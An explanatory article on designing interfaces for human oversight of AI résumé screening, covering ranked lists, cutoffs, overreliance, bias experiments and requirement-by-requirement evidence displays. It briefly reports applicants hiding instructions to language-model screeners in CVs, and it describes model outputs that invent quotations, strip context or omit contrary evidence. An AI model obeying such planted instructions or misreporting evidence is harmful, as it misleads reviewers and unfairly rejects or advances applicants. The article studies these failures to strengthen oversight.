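# Interface design for human oversight of AI-assisted candidate screening

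## How AI screening works and where the human reviewer comes in

Candidate screening is the stage of hiring at which an employer decides whom to interview. Recruiters used to do this by reading applications. Many now start from the output of a screening system, which is software that scores, ranks, filters or summarises applications. A reviewer, usually a recruiter or the manager of the team with the vacancy, then examines the output and decides who advances. Employers and lawmakers count on this person to catch the software's mistakes. This is usually called human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does.

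Employers use the software largely because they receive more applications than their staff can read. Fortune (2026) reports an average of around 254 applicants per job ad on Greenhouse, a large hiring platform. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates* puts the Greenhouse average for 2025 at about 242, nearly triple the 2017 level. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, which draws on data from 165 million applications, reports that recruiters handle 93% more applications than in 2021, in teams 14% smaller, and that employers hire 0.5% of applicants. Greenhouse and Gem both sell recruiting software to a particular clientele, so the numbers may not apply to a small firm or a public body.

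Estimates of how many employers use AI vary by survey. In a June 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a résumé-software company, 87% of US hiring managers used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. (The company gives its sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another.) *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, the US professional body for HR staff, found that 46% of organisations expect to use AI in HR this year. Part of the gap is probably because the first survey counts individual managers, including any who paste a CV into ChatGPT, while the second covers whole organisations.

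### One application, from advert to decision

In an invented example, a hospital advertises for a data analyst with a quantitative degree or three years' equivalent experience, knowledge of SQL (the standard language for querying databases), and two years' work with patient records. Of the 400 applicants, 60 are suitable, but nobody at the hospital knows which. The screening system places 40 applicants in a top group. One suitable applicant studied biology and then spent four years in a clinic's audit office, where she produced reports from the admissions database in PostgreSQL, a common database program that uses SQL.

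The software needs a list of requirements before it can assess her. Someone types the list in, or the software extracts it from the advert. If the list omits the phrase about equivalent experience, the hospital will be screening for a different job from the one it advertised. Erin Bortz, who manages recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, told IT Brew that her tool can suggest keywords from a marketing job description, but she then has to judge whether they are the right signals and perhaps add a criterion such as technical search-engine experience. AI can influence the process even earlier. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals for *Resume-ing Control* and found that generative AI was defining job qualifications and drafting interview rubrics, while the recruiters maintained that they had the final say.

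Next the software parses the CV, splitting it into employers, dates, degrees and skills. An odd layout or a missing date can cause the software to put a job in the wrong field or lose it. The software then compares the parsed text with each requirement and records how well they match.

A score combines the matches. Suppose the hospital gives SQL a weight of 0.4 and the other two requirements 0.3 each, and that every match runs from 0 to 1:

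score = 0.3 × experience + 0.4 × SQL + 0.3 × patient records

The biology graduate gets 0.6 for experience and 1 for SQL. Her CV says "admissions database" where the advert says "patient records", so the system gives her only 0.2 for that requirement. Her total score is 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.64. If the system had matched the two phrases and given her 0.9, she would have scored 0.85. If the fortieth applicant scored 0.80, that difference in wording has put her outside the top group. Her score also depends on the weights, which Huntress leaves to its recruiting staff to assign.

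The system sorts the 400 applications by score. The cutoff is the rank or score below which the employer rejects applications or, in practice, nobody opens them. The reviewer sees the sorted list and acts on it. An override is a decision that differs from the system's recommendation.

### Keyword filters, ranking models and language models

The oldest kind of screening system applies fixed rules instead of computing a weighted sum. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes in its *Key findings* on automated recruitment employers that start the process with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. A keyword filter works in much the same way. One that searches for "SQL" as a separate word will miss "PostgreSQL" and drop the biology graduate. The mistake is crude, but anyone who knows the rule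 can reproduce and fix it.

A learned ranking model has no such rule to inspect. Developers train it on past cases, and it outputs a score for each new one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a model in daily use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The model predicts how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job posting and passes the highest-scoring CVs to a recruiter, who can also ignore them and search by keyword and filter. Jobindex uses it to find people in a database of over 180,000 CVs rather than to sift applications, but the scoring step is of the same type. The company trained the model on feedback from candidates whom its recruiters had contacted about a job. The score therefore reflects, at least partly, whether a candidate would welcome being contacted, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a measure of whether the candidate can do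 the work.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, also write a paragraph about the applicant, which the reviewer may read instead of the CV. A model could wrongly describe the biology graduate as having "limited healthcare experience", and the sentence would look as credible as a true one. Applicants can also try to influence the model by hiding instructions to it in their CVs. In the survey behind Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants doing this.

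A single product can combine all of these, first filtering candidates, then ranking the rest with a model, and then adding a written summary. A reviewer who sees only the summary may not know that a filter ran first.

### Following the system and departing from it

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The possible results for a single application depend on whether the system was right and what the reviewer did.

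| | Reviewer follows the system | Reviewer departs from the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Good decision. The system recommends a suitable analyst and the reviewer invites her. | Underreliance. The system recommends a suitable analyst and the reviewer rejects her. |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance. The system ranks a suitable analyst below the cutoff and the reviewer rejects her. | Useful override. The system ranks a suitable analyst below the cutoff and the reviewer invites her anyway. |

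Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Researchers calculate measures of reliance from the counts in the four cells. As the table shows, either error can lead to a false rejection, which is the rejection of an applicant who meets the job's requirements. Overreliance can also send an unsuitable applicant to interview.

Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use an older definition, in which people use automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that this is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes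 what automation researchers call learned carelessness. A reviewer can also overrely on the system without any bias, for example when they have only an hour to read 300 files.

The table assumes that the reviewer looked at each candidate's file. If the biology graduate is ranked 212th and nobody opens her file, her case falls into the overreliance cell by default, even though nobody weighed the system's advice.

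### Why false rejections rarely come to light

The hospital will probably notice an unsuitable applicant at the interview, but it won't find out if it rejects a suitable one, who then takes a job elsewhere. An employer has only a weak incentive to look for these mistaken rejections, because it still fills the post and the applicant bears most of the loss.

In the example, even if all 40 people in the top group are suitable, 20 of the 60 suitable candidates are outside it. Each unsuitable person in the group leaves out one more. A reviewer who reads only the top group will miss all of these suitable candidates, even with perfect judgement.

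Data that would correct the software are also missing. At Jobindex, recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates over 27 months. According to Kaya and Bogers, 14.86% responded positively, 13.67% responded negatively, and the rest did not respond. Candidates who were not contacted could give no feedback, and Jobindex does not know which of the contacted candidates got the job.

Someone has to look for the candidates that an AI tool leaves out. According to IT Brew, the consultancy West Monroe did this before adopting an AI sourcing tool from Gem. For six months it ran the tool alongside its own manual selection, found that the tool left out candidates its reviewers preferred, and worked with Gem to adjust it. The test measured disagreement rather than error, because a reviewer's preference does not prove that a candidate is suitable. Gaube and colleagues would call this kind of test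 systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases. A reviewer looking at one list can do only real-time oversight, which covers single outputs.

Without such checks, recruiters and HR staff mostly have suspicions about whether AI rejects qualified candidates, and surveys of those suspicions don't measure error rates. Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) found that only 21% of US recruiters were very confident their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates. Its US sample included 219 recruiters, so that is a few dozen people. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US HR employees, 47% thought AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced.

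### How often people review the rejections

The ICO spoke with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It published its findings on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the regulator concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

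In one case in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager sees each candidate rated red, amber or green and can open everyone's answers. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she starts with the greens, reads some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button, and UK law attaches extra safeguards to such decisions. The same process can therefore involve proper human review for a successful candidate but not for an unsuccessful one. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common this is.

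Surveys do yield percentages, but they disagree wildly:

- In the US, 65% of respondents to the MyPerfectResume survey said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, and 14% said it rejects more than half.
- Resume Genius asked US hiring managers something similar for its 2026 Hiring Insights Report. In CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% said AI can advance or reject people with limited human review, and 19% said it screens some out by rules that people set.
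- A 2024 Resume Builder survey of business leaders, cited by SHRM, found 71% letting AI reject candidates without human oversight.
- In the UK, the background-checking company Zinc surveyed 1,000 HR and talent professionals. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*, 62% rely on AI to screen candidates and 37% automate rejections entirely.

Wording explains some of the spread, but not all of it. An employer whose only automatic rejection comes from a kill question about the right to work could truthfully answer yes to the first survey and still not count among the 6% in the second. MyPerfectResume, Resume Genius and Resume Builder also all serve job seekers, whose worry about AI is good for these companies' business. All four surveys record what people say about their workplace, which may differ from what happens there. The manager in the ICO's case might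 well have answered that a human reviews every rejection.

### What the reviewer needs and what a screen can supply

Putting a person at the end of the process is not enough for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is causal power, which means the person can change the outcome. They suggest that for an AI tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough if the overseer can overwrite or disregard the output and report problems to the provider. They exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. A button for restoring a rejected analyst would be a pseudo-option if the hospital had already hired somebody else.

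Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. The hospital's reviewer would need to see that the biology graduate lost her place over patient records, and what her CV includes about them.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. It fails when a person is exhausted or the work is so dull that their attention drifts. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk at hand. An HR manager who must invite only the strongest candidates and also guard against unfair scores may have conflicting intentions.

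All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so a reviewer who could not have known about a mistake is not morally responsible for it, regardless of the employer's policy.

An interface can clearly supply much of the first two conditions, causal power and epistemic access, by offering a control that works, provided the employer honours the result, and by showing the evidence. The technical design features that Sterz and colleagues list bear only on these two conditions, while self-control and fitting intentions depend on the person and the working environment. That division is a little too sharp, because some of what they class as environment is also interface design, such as hiding the AI's output until the reviewer has formed a view, or requiring a report after every override, which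 they warn may discourage people from overriding at all. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests.

An interface cannot give a reviewer more time. A reviewer with four hours can spend six minutes on each of the 40 applicants in the top group, or 36 seconds on each applicant if they review all 400.

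## How the ranked list directs the reviewer's attention

The hospital's reviewer has four hours for 400 applications, or 36 seconds per file. She will probably start at the top of the sorted list and stop when she runs out of time or has enough people to interview, rather than dividing her time evenly. The order therefore determines much of the outcome before she has judged anyone. The scores, grades and labels beside the names then influence how she reads the files she opens.

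### What a perfect review of the top group misses

Suppose that 30 of the 60 suitable applicants are in the top 40 and the other 30 are among the remaining 360. A reviewer who opens only the top 40 files and judges them all correctly will still miss half of the suitable applicants. Reading those 40 files more carefully would not help her find the other 30, and neither would a better display of the evidence in each file.

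The system will look good to the reviewer. Three in four of the files she opens belong to suitable applicants, five times the 15% she would expect from picking at random. About one in twelve of the other 360 applicants is also suitable. If she opens five of those files at random, there is a 65% chance that she finds nobody suitable and decides the cutoff is fine.

An applicant can also fall below the cutoff at several employers if they all use the same software. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes employers that share one screening vendor. Of the people who applied four times, 10% were rejected every time, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers found no such excess in data from another study of 83,000 applications sent to 108 large US firms during the same period.

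### Which files get opened

An application can fail without any person or program rejecting it, because it sits too far down the list. Applicants often imagine instead that a program deleted their CV. The résumé company Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters and HR professionals, and 92% said their systems do not automatically reject résumés for formatting or content, according to BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants*. They blamed the volume of applications and the timing of submissions. The sample is tiny, and larger surveys found more automatic rejection.

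*Why You Didn't Hear Back* (Oregon State Ecampus, 2025), a university careers post, explains that the software often shows the highest-ranked candidates first by default, perhaps under labels such as "Tier 1" and "Tier 3", and that recruiters with a busy vacancy often look only at the top. The post offers advice rather than data, but *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023), which draws on work with the HR department of a large European firm, is consistent with this. HR officers there chose a sort order from the fields their platform offered, which included the applicant's last name. They sometimes searched the whole pool and sometimes only part of it. They aimed to spend a minute on each candidate and mainly looked for people who met the basic requirements, without much concern for ranking them.

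Alvarez and colleagues model this as two search problems. In "best-k", the reviewer scores every candidate and selects the k highest. In "good-k", she goes down the list and stops once she has found k candidates who are good enough. The order of the list cannot change the result of a best-k search if the reviewer is perfectly consistent, but in a good-k search it alone can decide which of two equally suitable candidates is selected.

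Suppose the hospital wants to interview ten people, and the 30 suitable applicants are spread evenly through the top 40. A reviewer who stops after finding ten will read about 13 files and leave the other 20 unread, even though they are within the software's cutoff of 40. This creates a second cutoff at about 13 that nobody set and that won't appear in the system's settings.

Reviewers can't avoid using some shortcut when the applicant pool is very large. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on AI-assisted recruitment, was designed to allow for this. In one part, which followed a normal hiring process with thousands of applicants, recruiters with access to AI interview results could concentrate on candidates who had completed the interview and passed the platform's threshold, while recruiters without access might fall back on a résumé score. Removing one ranking may therefore just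 shift reviewers' attention to another.

### A separate form at Google DeepMind

Even people inside a company may not know what happens to applications that never reach them. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a document from Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. According to Love, in *Google's DeepMind team warns job seekers of unreliable HR filters*, the team encouraged applicants to fill out a special form alongside the normal application. The team called the chance that the normal system would wrongly reject a CV, or deliver it too late, "non-trivial", and promised that a team member would see the application of anyone who used the form.

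A company spokesperson denied that the company's systems filter out applicants incorrectly, and said the team had set up the form "to go past the recruiter review" and send CVs directly to team members.

Bloomberg attributed the screening to Google's internal AI systems, but the sentences it quoted from the document mention only "an applications system". If recruiters reviewed the applications, as the company's reply suggests, people may have made some or all of the mistakes that worried the team. The case shows that a hiring team distrusted the normal route enough to build another one, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate because Bloomberg didn't report how many suitable applicants were lost.

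The second route has its own selection problem, because the document asked readers not to share it widely. The form would mostly help applicants who knew somebody or happened to see the link. At the hospital, a similar form might help the biology graduate if she had a friend in the analytics team, but it wouldn't help an equally suitable applicant at rank 213 who knew nobody there.

### Rank still matters when everyone is visible

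Position affects choices even when the whole list is visible without scrolling. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 online workers to choose their top four from a list of ten candidates for each of three jobs: shopping, event staffing and moving assistance. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and all ten fitted on one page. Participants saw each candidate's completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability. The researchers told them that an algorithm had ranked the candidates using full résumés that participants could not see.

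After accounting for the visible features, the researchers found that a lower rank still reduced a candidate's chances. In their simpler model, moving down about three places roughly halved the odds of being someone's first choice and cut the odds of making the top four by about a fifth. These figures convert the model's standardised coefficients into places on a ten-person list. The effects were smaller but still statistically significant in a model that also included interactions between the features.

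Some of this may be sensible, because the ranking gives reviewers information about résumés they haven't read. It becomes a problem when a reviewer has the same file the software had and still gives the rank extra weight. The hospital's software has already marked the biology graduate down over patient records, so if her low rank then makes the reviewer doubt her experience, the same mistake counts against her twice.

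Fatigue is a separate problem. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a reviewer whose judgement worsens with each file. In one version, the score she gives is the true score plus an error that averages

−0.005 × (t − 1)

where t is the candidate's place in the queue and scores run from 0 to 1. The first candidate loses nothing and the fortieth loses 0.195 on average, so somebody worth 0.85 in fortieth place looks like 0.655. The researchers chose the 0.005 themselves, so it shows how fatigue could reorder people and says nothing about how tired real recruiters get.

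In another version, fatigue made the scores more erratic without lowering them. The simulated reviewer had to choose six people from 120 in no particular order, and strong candidates were rare. It often did better by stopping once it had found six good-enough people than by reading all 120, because by the end its judgements were so noisy that it picked the wrong ones. Telling a tired reviewer to read everything can therefore lead to worse choices.

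Alvarez and colleagues also cite two studies of real evaluators, both in colleges. In one, admissions officers treated the same applicant more favourably after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. In the other, some students got better grades than others for equal work because the platform's default order was alphabetical by surname. Neither study is about hiring, but if the first effect carries over, reviewers working down a list sorted from best to worst would judge candidates in the middle less favourably, since everyone before them has a higher score.

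### What a recommendation does to people's choices

Many screens also show a grade or the word "recommended" next to a candidate's name. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how recommendations change people's choices when the AI prefers one race, with an analysis covering 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios.

In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with each participant assigned one of these three groups. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled race. These four candidates had résumés of similar quality, which the researchers had checked with a separate panel. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications. He was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive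 participants.

Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose either two white men and one other candidate, or one white man and two others. The researchers measured how often people chose the majority-white option. The jobs were either high-status, such as computer systems analyst, or low-status, such as housekeeper.

There was no working AI behind the screen. Everyone first completed a scenario without recommendations, followed by three with simulated ones in random order:

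- a neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate
- a moderately biased AI preferred one group, at rates that the researchers took from tests of three real language models or reversed
- a severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other

The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose a white majority.

| Simulated AI | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
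|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found that participants followed the AI's bias in either direction. For high-status jobs, they chose a white majority 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured white candidates and a non-white majority 90.7% of the time when it favoured non-white candidates. Their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's own rates when its bias was moderate, and were slightly less biased than the AI's when its bias was severe. Three of the sixteen comparisons between a biased AI and a neutral AI or no AI were not statistically significant,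 and all three involved moderate bias.

Having a low opinion of the AI gave people limited protection from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor quality, an AI that recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs still made a white majority 44.6% less likely. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. The researchers suggest that familiar bias is easier to notice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices, but the results give employers reason not to assume that sceptical reviewers judge candidates independently of the AI.

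The 13% result is weak evidence that taking an implicit association test makes people less likely to follow a biased AI, and it is usually treated with too little caution. The test is a timed sorting exercise, which here measured how strongly people associate race with social status. Some participants took it before the screening task and others took it afterwards. According to the University of Washington's account of the study, bias dropped 13% when people took the test first. In the paper, stereotype-defying choices rose by about 13% in some conditions, but no pairwise comparison was statistically significant. The significant interaction was between task order and job status, across all the AI conditions together. People's scores on the test did not help predict their decisions.

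The experiment has other limits. The AI was simulated, ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers removed the dates from them. All the candidates were men. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel, without requiring them to be HR professionals, although previous hiring experience did not help predict participants' choices. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between it and later scenarios. The neutral condition is a better comparison in this respect because it was included in the random order.

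More important for oversight, people could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, because the four main candidates were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can almost completely determine the choice between similar candidates, but not whether people would reject a clearly better applicant on the AI's advice. Ties are common near a cutoff, however, and a small systematic preference could decide many of them.

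Participants picked the unqualified man in 345 of the original 2,300 trials (15%), although the AI never recommended him. The researchers excluded those trials, plus others in which the AI had shown the wrong mix of recommendations. Under a four-minute limit, some people evidently missed an obvious problem on their own.

Evidence from recruiters is more mixed. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a better AI, which looks like "falling asleep at the wheel". Another study they cite found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cites a 2017 study by Horton of an online labour platform. Algorithmic recommendations increased the share of vacancies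 filled there, but that doesn't show whether employers passed over better applicants.

### Who else is on the screen

Employers can change the make-up of the displayed group as well as its order. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked over 4,900 online workers to choose and rank four of eight fictional candidates to recommend to a friend. Women made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each slate. The researchers assigned genders to the profiles at random and shuffled the order, so neither qualifications nor position could explain a consistent preference for one gender.

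If four candidates are chosen from a slate that is half women and gender makes no difference, all four should be women only 1.4% of the time, and exactly two should be women about 51% of the time. Choices from balanced slates fitted this pattern in ten of the 14 occupations, including plumber and orthopaedic surgeon, where women hold 3.5% and 5.3% of real jobs. For most of these ten, the choices also matched the slate's gender mix when it was 25% or 75% women.

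The slate of candidates shown to a reviewer strongly influences who gets chosen. If a screening system shows her two women out of eight candidates and she has no gender preference, about a quarter of her choices will be women. Her decisions would look fair given the candidates she saw, but they would reproduce the gender balance of the software's earlier selection.

Changing the slate did not remove every preference. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 of 100 participants who saw a balanced slate chose four women, and women took 60% of all places. For nannies, women took 58%. Female participants accounted for most of both results, and they preferred women even on slates that were already 75% women. For dermatologists and urologists, the balanced slates produced a smaller preference for men.

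Peng and colleagues used no real AI ranking, and choosing a doctor for a friend differs from hiring one. Sühr and colleagues came closer to a working product by testing a fair-ranking algorithm, which moves under-represented candidates up the list. The algorithm raised women's share of first choices for moving jobs from 10.3% to 27.7%, but their share of all four choices only from 23.3% to 28.5%. It had less effect when participants could see that the women had completed fewer tasks than the men. Neither experiment defined which candidates were suitable, so they measure representation but not false rejections.

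### Bands, shuffled order and hidden scores

A system can group applicants into bands such as "strong match" and "possible match" without ranking them inside each one. This avoids the false precision of treating a score of 0.80 as better than 0.79. That precision matters because a language model's preference can change with the order in which candidates are listed. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the edge of a band is still a cutoff, and a band's name works much like a recommendation. The recruiting manager in the ICO's case had red, amber and green bands and barely looked at the reds. Metaview, a recruiting-software company, advises employers not to use its fit groups to set which applications recruiters open first until they have gone through a batch without wanting to change any of the system's reasons.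 This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that bands lead to better decisions.

Shuffling the order within a band would spread the effects of position across applicants. If the hospital's reviewer stops after 13 of the top 40 files, the reviewer still reads no more files, but shuffling keeps the same sort of applicant from always coming last. Sühr and colleagues tested a similar approach by showing some participants all ten candidates in random order. For moving jobs, women received 22.0% of first choices when the order was random, compared with 10.3% under TaskRabbit's ranking, which had placed most of them low. For shopping, the increase was smaller, from 20.7% to 24.5%.

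Those participants still believed that an algorithm had ranked the list, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they know the order is random. Shuffling also throws away information if the ranking tracks quality at all. In simulations by Alvarez and colleagues, once the rank correlation between position and quality reached 0.5, a reviewer who stopped early did nearly as well as one who read everything. It makes sense to group candidates whom the score can't reliably tell apart into bands, shuffle within each band, and keep the bands in order.

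If the interface hides the scores but still sorts by them, they continue to influence the reviewer through the order, and the reviewer can no longer see why one person comes before another. Fully hiding the scores requires an order unrelated to them. *Better Together* includes a field test of hidden AI output with real recruiters. Every candidate completed an AI interview, but only a randomly chosen group of recruiters saw the report, and the managers who later interviewed the candidates did not know which recruiters had seen it. Recruiters in that part of the study could read every application in detail. A reviewer with 400 files and four hours cannot, so somebody still has to decide where to start. An employer could also delay showing the score until the reviewer has formed a view.

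### Reading a sample from below the cutoff

None of these layouts gets the lower 360 applications opened. The hospital could instead pick 36 of them at random. Since 30 of the 360 are suitable, the expected number in the sample is

36 × 30 / 360 = 3

The number of suitable people in the sample will vary by chance. About nine times in ten it will be between one and five, and about 4% of the time it will be zero. The hospital can invite the suitable people it finds and also estimate how many it is missing. The sample covers a tenth of the unread files, so finding three suitable people suggests there are about 30 below the cutoff. An estimate from one vacancy is rough, and pooling samples from several similar vacancies would make it more reliable.

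The reviewer could read ranks 41 to 76 instead. If the score is at all informative, she will probably find more suitable people there than in a random sample of 36, so this is better for filling the vacancy. But she would learn little about the rest of the list. For example, she would miss the biology graduate at rank 212, who has a one-in-ten chance of being in the random sample.

Kaya and Bogers describe another method at Jobindex, where recruiters supplement the recommendations with manual searches. A search for "PostgreSQL" and "admissions" would find the biology graduate immediately, but unlike random sampling, it requires the recruiter to already suspect what the software has missed.

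The reviewer should probably not know which files come from the sample. If each is labeled "below cutoff", she sees a negative recommendation before she starts reading. Mixing the 36 files with the top 40 and removing the scores would give a fairer comparison. But at six minutes each, the extra files add 3 hours and 36 minutes, almost doubling the work. If she has only the original four hours, she gets just over three minutes for each of the 76 files.

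Some vendors recommend a weaker version. 100Hires' *How to Screen 400+ Job Applications Without Losing Good Candidates* suggests sending people below a threshold to a review queue instead of rejecting them, at least until the employer has checked the scoring. It recommends manually reviewing the rankings after the first 30 to 50 scored candidates and tightening the automation once the employer trusts the results. At the hospital, a batch of 40 would contain about six suitable people. A system that misses half of them would misplace about three, which a reviewer could easily attribute to chance. The queue also helps only if somebody reads it, and after tightening the automation, the employer stops learning about new mistakes.

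A reviewer who is enthusiastic about an applicant below the cutoff may be wrong too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average, though the review warns against concluding that less discretion is always better. The hospital should therefore compare how the sampled applicants and the top group do at interview before it moves the cutoff, using interviewers who don't know which group each person came from.

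## Showing the evidence for each job requirement

The hospital's reviewer has three to six minutes per file to decide whether the applicant meets three requirements. The biology graduate's score of 0.64 is little help, because it doesn't show which requirement lowered it. A requirement-by-requirement display gives each requirement its own row, with the system's judgement and an evidence passage, the exact part of the application the system cites for that judgement. The reviewer can then check each judgement by comparing a few words from the application with a few words from the advert.

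### Building a row

The hospital first has to settle the wording of each requirement. "Two years' work with patient records" is ambiguous, because a clinic's admissions data might or might not count. If the hospital wants to count them, it should add "including admissions data" before it assesses anyone. Otherwise it may judge later applicants by a different standard. The requirement for a quantitative degree or three years' equivalent experience has to stay in one row, with two ways of meeting it.

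The system then looks for relevant passages in the CV and any cover letter or form answers. An application is short enough for a language model to read in full, so the system doesn't have to rely on keywords. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that does this with scientific papers by giving the model a claim and every sentence of the cited paper.

Next, a model judges whether the passages support the requirement. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts for medical claims: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. These verdicts would also suit hiring.

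Ordinary software can then check that the quoted words are in the application. The check needs some tolerance, because otherwise a line break or a different style of quotation mark would make a genuine quotation fail. But too much tolerance can let false quotations pass. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) counts a quotation as genuine if at least 80% of its words overlap with the source. Suppose an applicant writes "I have not used SQL at work" and the model quotes "I have used SQL at work". Every word of the false quotation is in the original, so it could pass. The display should therefore use the model's quotation only to find the relevant passage in the application, and show the passage as the applicant wrote it.

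Finally, the software links the passage to its place in the file the applicant sent, so that one click opens the page with the surrounding lines visible. The link should not lead to the parsed text, where a two-column CV may be scrambled. Layout can also affect the model's judgement. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that open language models made unstable screening decisions when CVs had the same qualifications but different wording, structure or text-extraction quality.

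### The same row going wrong

This is what the row for patient records should look like for the biology graduate:

| Requirement | Judgement | Evidence passage | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' work with patient records, including admissions data | Supported | "Audit office, 2021–2025. Monthly reports from the admissions database in PostgreSQL." | CV, page 1, Employment |

The row can go wrong in at least four ways. In each case below, the judgement is still "Supported".

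| Fault | Evidence passage on the screen | What the application contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | "Managed electronic patient records for three years" | No such words |
| Real quotation that doesn't support the judgement | "Certificate in patient confidentiality, 2022" | The same words, which show training but not work with records |
| Quotation stripped of context | "work with patient records" | "I hope to move into work with patient records" |
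| Contrary evidence left out | "Audit office, 2021–2025. Monthly reports from the admissions database in PostgreSQL." | The same words, plus a form answer: "From 2022 I reported only on repair costs" |

An exact-match check catches only the invented quotation. It tests whether the quoted words appear in the application, and in the other three cases they do. It doesn't assess what the words mean, what comes before them or what the applicant wrote on another page. A green tick beside each "verified" quotation could therefore do harm if the reviewer thinks it means someone has verified the judgement.

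The other faults need different remedies. A reviewer can spot the irrelevant certificate herself if the interface shows the requirement and the passage side by side. If it shows the whole sentence, she can also see the missing words "I hope to move into". Omitted evidence is the hardest to notice, because the faulty row looks exactly like the correct one. To catch this fault, either the system would have to search separately for contrary evidence and show it with the supporting passages, or the reviewer would have to read the entire application.

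Omission can also cause a false rejection. The system might mark the requirement "Not supported", quote only "BSc Biology" and leave out the audit office. The quotation is genuine, but a reviewer in a hurry has little reason to look further.

### How often quotations support the claim

Zhang and colleagues compared how often language models quote accurately with how often the quotations support the models' claims. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions, gave them sections of four medical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations, and another model judged whether they supported the claims. The researchers then had a model look for better evidence in the sections that the answering model had already read. The table shows results for five of the models.

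| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after searching for better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

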